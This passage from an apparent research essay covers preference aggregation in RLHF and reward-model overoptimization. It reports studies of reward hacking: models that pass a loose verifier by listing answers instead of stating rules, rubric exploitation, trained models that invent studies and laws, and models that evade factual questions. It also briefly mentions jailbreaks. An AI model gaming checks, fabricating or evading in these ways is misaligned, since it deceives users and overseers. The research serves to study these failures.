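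Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. This assumption fits idiosyncratic reactions fairly well, but not users who consistently want long answers, because their deviations are positive for every long response.

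Shirali and colleagues looked for disagreements in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They used the answers to estimate utilities for political groups, then calculated Borda counts. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although it was no group's favorite, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. In 20% of the questions, the Borda ranking depended on how often each answer appeared in the comparisons. The utilities came from a choice model applied to one answer per person, so these results illustrate what could happen with realistic disagreement but don't measure how often pooled rewards go wrong in practice.

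A developer can change the voting rule without meaning to. When several annotators judge each pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, whether they win 51% or 99% of the votes.

A pooled reward can also average over the instructions annotators were given. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The reward model trained only on harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, and the one trained only on helpfulness judgments did so for 52%. The one trained on both did so for 25%, a balance between helpfulness and safety that nobody had chosen.

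### How far the result can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a ratio they call distortion. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a method produces, and take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 3 means that users might get only a third of the achievable average utility.

They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers A to B with probability $\sigma\big(k(u_A - u_B)\big)$. A larger $k$ means less noise. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

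$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

when there are many possible responses, even with unlimited users.

To see why, let $k = 5$. Suppose 20% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the other 80% give A 0 and every other response 0.1. A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always votes for it and the majority votes against it only 62% of the time. The other responses also split evenly with one another. The votes therefore barely distinguish A from the other responses, although A's average utility is 0.20 and each of theirs is 0.08. If the chance of a vote rose linearly with utility, counting votes would reveal the average. It doesn't here because the logistic curve flattens, as it did in the 70/30 population.

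Gölz and colleagues showed that Borda count has a distortion of at most $D(k)^2$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) proved an upper bound of $2D(k)$, which is lower when $k$ exceeds about 3.8. The last column uses the smaller bound.

| $k$ | Chance of choosing a response that is better by 1 | Best possible guarantee | Guarantee for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
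| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Borda's guarantee can't be much better than this, because its distortion is at least roughly $k$ when $k$ is large. Asking each person only for their favorite among many responses is worse. Alipour and Goyal show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with $k$, up to a limit that depends on the number of responses.

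These figures apply when training can move the language model anywhere. Gölz and colleagues show that if training limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, the distortion of the usual method can grow exponentially with $k$. In their example, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never writes. Because the reward model mainly fits those comparisons, it reverses the correct order of the two responses that the language model can actually produce.

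An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves $D(k)$ even with the limit. It uses no reward model and searches for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of the votes. The resulting policy gets at least half of the votes against the policy with the highest average utility, so its own average utility can't be too far below the highest. Borda count is less direct because it compares responses only by their records against all the others.

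Distortion describes the worst possible population, which may differ greatly from a model's real users. It also assumes a common unit of utility and a true zero, both of which annotation lacks. The average is meaningful only if a utility of 1 is worth the same to everyone, and the ratio is meaningful only if zero is a real reference level, such as a worthless response. Adding 1 to all the utilities in the example would reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.1 without changing any votes.

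### Attempts to recover average utility

Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous choices can't reveal average reward, even with only two responses and two types of user. The result holds for any continuous choice model, so replacing the logistic curve doesn't help. Therefore, no method can reliably use such data to find the single policy that maximizes average reward.

Progress is possible when we know who made each choice. Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to direct preference optimization that needs only pairs of choices by the same person. It uses these pairs to estimate how much reward differences vary across people, then adjusts the predicted vote for that variation. This correction is approximate. Aiyer and Shao study how many repeated votes an exact ranking requires.

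If one annotator of every type labels each pair, unanimous votes can be used to recover the total utility difference exactly. Take two types whose utility differences between A and B are $a$ and $b$. Both choose A with probability $\sigma(a)\sigma(b)$ and both choose B with probability $\sigma(-a)\sigma(-b)$. The ratio of these probabilities is $e^{a+b}$, so its logarithm is the total, $a+b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = -3$, the two annotators agree only 29% of the time, but when they agree, they choose B 88% of the time, which correctly indicates that B has the higher average utility.

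The drawback is that the method throws away every split vote. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no loss function of the kind they consider can use the split votes and still find the right policy. In a test with three simulated types who liked different lengths, unanimous labels raised the share of pairs that a reward model ranked correctly from 89.6% to 93.9%. But each label took more votes, because the researchers kept sampling until all three types agreed. They suggest that fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the results may be more practical.

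*The Sign Estimator*, by Aouad and colleagues, still uses anonymous choices but relies on symmetry to ensure that the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility. A mixed logit with normally distributed coefficients meets the symmetry condition. Under this condition, the vote splits evenly if A and B have the same average utility, and raising A's average can only raise A's share of the vote.

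The usual reward model can still go wrong under symmetry because it has to fit the size of every majority with a single set of scores. Aouad and colleagues show that when differences in features are normally distributed, the model in effect averages people's coefficients, with less weight on those who choose decisively. The sign estimator doesn't use the size of the majority. It finds the reward function that matches as many individual votes as possible, using a smooth approximation that computers can optimize.

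A test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini read summaries of real people's answers to about 500 survey questions and estimated how each person would choose between responses from HH-RLHF. The angle between the estimated and true average coefficients was 63° with the usual method and 41° with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked against the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five groups using their linked choices.

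The simulated population was not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some asymmetry. But members' probabilities of choosing a given response typically differed by only about 10 percentage points, and language models may understate how much real people differ. The method would still get the 70/30 population wrong. It also recovers only the order of responses, not how much better one is than another. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

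### What should be aggregated

All of these repairs aim at average utility, which has been the standard measure of welfare in economics since John Harsanyi defended it in 1955. Shirali and colleagues add the technical argument that choices leave an unknown constant in each person's rewards, and only a weighted sum of rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants. For example, adding 10 to one person's rewards can change the ranking under a rule that helps whoever is worst off. This argument applies to data without an opt-out. If everyone could say which responses were worse than nothing, each person's rewards would have a meaningful zero point, and other rules would become usable.

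A weighted sum still needs weights, and choices alone can't show who cares more. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, but their own example shows why doing so is appealing in other cases. If most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off, they will vote against including information about grants for poor students. Leaving it out saves the majority a little reading but could keep a poor student from going to college.

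Deciding by majority preference doesn't require comparing how much people care. Dai and Fleisig describe the tradition in social choice theory that judges a voting rule by principles, such as choosing any option that beats every other in a majority vote, instead of by the utility it produces. Nash learning from human feedback uses only vote shares, but it also does well when judged by utility, because it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility. If a developer has only anonymous comparisons, I expect the argument for the usual pooled reward to be convenience.

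A developer can also give different users different models. This is attractive for choices like summary length, where one user's choice doesn't affect others. It works less well for a request that could harm someone else, and Shirali and colleagues suggest that a shared policy may be better where a common standard of truth or safety matters. Separate models still involve some aggregation, because each one usually serves a group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population but not the groups within it. The paper studies whether a system that knows something about each user can extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once.

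Siththaranjan and colleagues used a more cautious method. Their reward model predicts a range of utilities for each response, and they scored each response by the bottom of its range. With this method, the model rated the harmful answer higher in 13% of jailbreaks, down from 25%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method nearly gives a veto to people who object to a response, which is much more suitable for dangerous requests than for requests for jokes.

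### Substitutes for a price

Hess notes that any attribute can replace price as the unit, so a transport researcher could measure everything in minutes. A useful unit has to be something that everyone wants more of or everyone wants less of, and the researcher has to be able to vary it separately from everything else.

Length fails both tests. Some people want longer answers and others want shorter, so the average coefficient may be close to zero, and dividing by it would produce very large values of uncertain sign. Longer answers also usually contain more content.

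Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers to state, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Stating an amount took the labelers roughly 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. The researchers then trained a language model to match the stated amounts, using a modified form of direct preference optimization.

The amounts helped determine which improvements the model made. In one experiment, labelers chose between two language models that differed on only three prompts. The payment-based method picked the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary direct preference optimization. In full training, the two methods favored the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). With each pair weighted by its stated value, the payment-based method led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on pairs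 that differed mainly in style, as one would expect if it gave up small improvements for large ones.

These payments don't measure welfare across people, because Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeler's answers. A labeler who offers $1, $2 and $3 then looks the same as one who offers $10, $20 and $30. This prevents a rich or extravagant labeler from dominating the data, but it also removes the common unit that was the reason for using money. Whitfill and Slocum say they are estimating the developer's preferences, not aggregating different people's, and the adjustment is reasonable for that purpose. The payments were also hypothetical, and people often state higher amounts than they would really spend. A choice experiment reduces this overstatement somewhat by putting a price on each option and inferring the value from choices.

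Waiting time may be a better unit for chatbot responses. Almost everyone would rather wait less, and a developer can assign delays at random without changing the text. If each second of delay lowers utility by 0.02 and a checked source raises it by 0.6, the source is worth a wait of 30 seconds. The people choosing would have to be users with something else to do, because a worker paid by the hour loses nothing by waiting. Adding up seconds would also give more influence to people with time to spare, just as adding up dollars gives more influence to people with money to spare.

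## Predicting within a design and optimizing against a reward

An economist with a model of the electricity survey could predict what share of households would leave the local utility if an unknown company offered 8 cents per kilowatt-hour on a two-year contract, or use the logsum to estimate the value of the extra choice. The company sets the offer, and every attribute is within the range the survey tested. The model's prediction may be wrong, but nobody chose the offer because the model overestimates its appeal.

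A developer uses a reward model to decide which texts to produce. Training or selection searches an enormous space of possible responses for the ones with the highest scores. Some responses score high because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, so a search for high scores also finds the model's errors.

### The best of 100 responses

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is $S = Q + E$, where true quality $Q$ and the reward model's error $E$ are independent standard normal variables. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so with $n = 100$ the highest score averages $2.51\sqrt{2} \approx 3.5$. Because quality and error have equal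 variance, a response's expected quality is half its score, and the selected response has a true quality of about 1.8 on average.

| Responses to choose from | Score of the selected response | Its true quality | True quality of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal variables. Quality accounts for a share $\mathrm{Var}(Q)/(\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E))$ of the gain in score. Under these assumptions, quality rises less than the score does, but searching longer always improves quality.

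That changes when the error is heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution. With normal errors, a very high score usually reflects both good quality and a fairly large error, because a huge error alone would be rarer. With heavy-tailed errors, one huge error is the likelier explanation, so the score provides almost no information about quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average quality of responses above a score threshold approaches the average for unselected responses as the threshold rises.

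For example, if the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the response with the highest reward out of 100 has an average true quality of about 0.7. Out of 10,000, the average is only about 0.16. With normal errors of the same variance, the averages would be 1.3 and 1.9.

### Extrapolation beyond the tested levels

Reward models also make systematic errors, which can be worse than random ones. Suppose the true quality of an answer that is $L$ hundred words long is $4L - L^2/2$, so quality rises up to 400 words and then falls. A developer collects judgments of answers with 100, 200 and 300 words, whose qualities are 3.5, 6 and 7.5. A straight line with a slope of 2 explains 98% of the variation among them. At 1,000 words, the line predicts a quality of 21.7, but the true value is −10. A search for the highest predicted quality among lengths up to 1,000 words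 will choose 1,000 words, because the prediction keeps rising with length.

The electricity survey is similarly limited because it offered fixed prices of only 7 and 9 cents, and two levels can't show whether utility changes linearly with price. A prediction for 8 cents is still fairly safe, since the utility at that price presumably lies between the other two. A prediction for 3 cents is less safe because customers might suspect a trick at such a low price.

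An economist can avoid this problem by predicting only within the tested levels. This is much harder for a developer, because nobody set levels for the features of a text. A response can also combine an ordinary length, tone and amount of detail in a way that no training pair did, which violates the overlap condition that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require for predictions about unseen texts.

### Firms optimize products too

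Firms use the estimates from choice experiments, often called conjoint estimates in marketing, both to predict market shares and to search for the most profitable product. That search faces the same selection effect, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate toward a prior expectation, with more shrinkage for more uncertain estimates. In the normal example, this means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change which response is chosen. The choice can change when some estimates are more reliable than others.

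The curse is usually much milder for a firm, however, because its products share a few coefficients. Suppose a product has ten attributes with two levels each, coded −1 and +1, and the firm picks the level of each with the higher estimated utility. If an attribute's true coefficient is $b$ and its estimate has a standard error of $s$, the firm overstates the utility of its pick by $2s\,\phi(b/s)$ on average, which is at most $0.8s$. Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density. With standard errors of 0.05, the average overstatement across all ten attributes totals at most 0.4, even though there are 1,024 possible products. Surveying four times as many people halves that limit.

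This calculation assumes that the ten attributes are the right ones. A firm can get that wrong, but its search is still limited to the attributes on the list, whereas a search for a high-scoring text can use anything that affects the score. For instance, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper on reward-model training, describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. More comparisons of the same kind won't necessarily correct this error, because the good responses in the data may contain more apologies than the worse ones.

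The firm also knows every product it can choose from. Zeng and colleagues point out that calculating the optimal policy exactly requires knowing every available action, and nobody can list every possible text. The developer also searches more intensively. A firm might run its optimization once, launch the product and learn from sales, whereas one training run described below scored about 307,000 responses with the same reward model. A firm that used software to rewrite its advertisements thousands of times against a fixed model of customers would have much the same problem as the developer.

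### The first measurements of overoptimization

Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\pi_0(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. The unit is the nat. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a divergence of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.6 nats for the best of 100. In the normal example, the optimal policy under a KL penalty has an average score of $2\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and an average true quality of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

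Gao, Schulman and Hilton needed more judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled comparisons with this "gold" model, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. They could then measure how the gold score changed as the proxy score rose.

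The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{reinforcement learning}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly it is lost. Under the first formula, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the training data, because independent normal errors can't explain it.

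Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimization, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A larger language model gained less from training but didn't overoptimize more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that don't train a separate reward model. Correcting for response length didn't remove the overoptimization.

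These experiments treat the gold model's score as the truth. They measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model's labels depart from what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Better reward models and ensembles

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward can't exceed

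$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data contain no information about the others. One can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those $2M$, and the maximum of many normal variables grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A developer should therefore allow more divergence as the data grow, but at most about 0.7 nats more for each doubling of the number of comparisons.

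They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that selection reached closely followed the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, a curve in $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they don't test what happens when training produces new kinds of text.

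Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did train the language models. They used two larger reward models to judge true quality, and measured the share of the gain in proxy score that came without a matching gain in true quality. With best-of-64 sampling, this share fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000. With 600 steps of reinforcement learning and weaker proxies, it was between 41% and 66%. True quality mostly leveled off instead of falling, perhaps because the training included a KL penalty. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

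Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed. This helps only with errors that the models don't share. If each of $k$ models has an error variance of 1 and their errors have correlation $c$, the average has an error variance of

$$c + \frac{1-c}{k}.$$

At $c = 0.5$, half of the variance remains no matter how many models are used. Models trained on the same comparisons may well make strongly correlated errors, because they learn from the same correlated features.

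Recent experiments fit this. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that averaging reward models from successive rounds of data collection gave no significant improvement over using the latest one. Larger reward models did better, and ensembles of them came close to the best method. Wang and colleagues used the lower of two scores from reward models built on different language models. This lengthened the responses, and AI judges preferred them to the starting model's 61% of the time, compared with 67% with a single reward model.

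### Automatic checks and rubrics

A developer who can check answers automatically doesn't need a learned reward, but the check may still accept bad answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. One checker tested only whether the output assigned the right direction to each train, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains. A stricter checker also renamed the trains, which leaves a real rule correct but makes a list fail. They trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker. The copy trained with the loose checker increasingly gave answers that passed without stating a rule, while the copy trained with the strict one rarely did.

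A flawed check doesn't always do much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained code-writing models with either a few tests per problem or about a hundred. The small test sets accepted many wrong programs and inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. Yet the model trained with the larger sets did 0.2 points better on new problems, and the preregistered analysis put the upper limit on that difference at 0.75 points. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and their share of the rewarded answers didn't grow during training. The model had about 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a more capable model trained for longer could still have found errors to exploit.

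A wrong answer that passes the check receives the same reward as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that this limits how well such errors can be detected from the check's results alone.

A rubric lists attributes, as a designed choice experiment does, so it can also omit ones that matter. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on medical and scientific questions, with another model grading each answer against a rubric. A panel of three stronger models then checked the grades. On the medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

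The strong grader didn't solve the larger problem. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it compared answers using the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78% without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random during training to limit exploitation. This might stop a model from tailoring its answers to particular criteria, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubrics.

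### A KL penalty as a substitute for a design range

A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model, whose responses were used to train the reward model. This resembles how an economist predicts only within the tested levels. An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), in which a model can write three outputs, shows the extent of this resemblance.

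| Output | Probability before training | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly but scores the rare, bad one highest. The formula for the optimal policy under a penalty of strength $\lambda$ gives these averages.

| Penalty | Average reward | Average acceptability |
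|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| $\lambda = 0.005$ | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A well-chosen penalty therefore helps a lot, but researchers can't identify it from the rewards, because these keep rising as acceptability falls. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

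A design range limits each attribute separately, while a limit on KL divergence restricts only the total change in probabilities. Under a limit of 4 nats, a language model can end up writing only the kind of response that it originally wrote 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues followed some of their training runs to 64 nats.

Average true quality can change only slightly when the divergence is very small. If true quality runs from 0 to 1, a divergence of $K$ nats changes its average by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. This limit is 0.1 at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it is 1, the full range of quality, so it gives no protection.

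*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an apparent failure at a tiny divergence. Between steps 15 and 45 of training on legal questions, accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged divergence rose only from 0.001 to 0.007. If those divergences covered whole responses, and the held-out cases resembled the training ones, accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 percentage points. But the log may give an average per token (a word or part of a word), which would add up to much more over a long answer, and chance could explain some of the drop. Overoptimization did occur, since accuracy on a larger sample had fallen by 43 points by the end of training.

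Heavy-tailed rewards weaken the penalty further. Suppose training increases the probability of responses with a reward of 1,000 to 0.001, which raises the average reward by about 1. This adds only about 0.013 nats to the divergence from the starting model if those responses originally had a probability of $10^{-9}$, as they might under a heavy-tailed distribution, but about 1 nat if they had a probability of $e^{-1000}$, as under an exponential distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence without being any better than the starting model.

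Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Using the best adversarial text they could find in 1% of responses would raise the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

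### Annotating the new outputs

A developer can collect new data on the responses the trained language model produces, instead of keeping the model near the old data. Annotators compare these responses, the developer retrains the reward model, and the cycle repeats. The comparisons now include responses that the old reward model overrated, so annotators can rank them lower.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that dividing the same total distance $d$ among $k$ rounds would raise the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$, if the coefficients stay constant and distances add up across rounds. Dividing the distance shouldn't reduce the losses from independent error, which are included in $\alpha$.

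Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with simulated annotators. In the first, the gold score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed above its starting level even at high divergence. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but gains faded after the third round and some overoptimization remained. Restarting each round from the original language model was safest, because models that had overoptimized were hard to repair.

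Wang and colleagues used fresh judgments during training. For a random share of responses, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by too much. Checking 20% of responses raised the trained model's win rate from 67% to 71%. Checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large hardly helped, although the expected penalty was the same.

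A design range is fixed before anyone uses the model, whereas new annotation covers only the outputs that training has already produced, and the next round of training can move beyond them. New annotation also depends on annotators recognizing the overrated responses, and people can become worse at judging a model's answers after it has trained on their approval. In all these experiments the gold model's judgments were correct by definition, so the results probably overstate how well new annotation works with people.

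### What held-out accuracy can show

Revelt and Train tested their model on each customer's last choice. That choice came from the same survey as the others, so the test was close to the model's intended use of predicting choices among similar offers. The test measured typical errors on typical questions, but not whether households would choose in real life as they did in the survey.

Held-out accuracy for a reward model is also an average over typical pairs, while optimization depends on the responses with the highest scores. In the normal example, the score ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, but of the two highest-scoring responses among 100, the one with the higher score is better only about 60% of the time. In the example with three outputs, the reward ranks 92% of random pairs of different outputs correctly, but the output it scores highest is the worst of the three. The pairs it ranks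 incorrectly are too rare to lower its accuracy much.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in trained models. Two of their reward models had the same held-out accuracy, 79.8%. One favored confident, specific answers, and the language models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other favored signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Language models trained on that one invented details in only 17% to 30% of cases, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

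Accuracy did seem to indicate how much of the gain in score was real. The share of the gain that wasn't matched by better true quality was similar under both reward models, at 41% and 43% for one starting model and 61% and 66% for the other. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss hold up equally well under optimization. But accuracy didn't show that one reward model would lead the model to fabricate and the other would lead it to evade. To find that out, a developer has to optimize against the reward model, at least by taking the best of 100 responses, and have someone who can check the answers judge the results.
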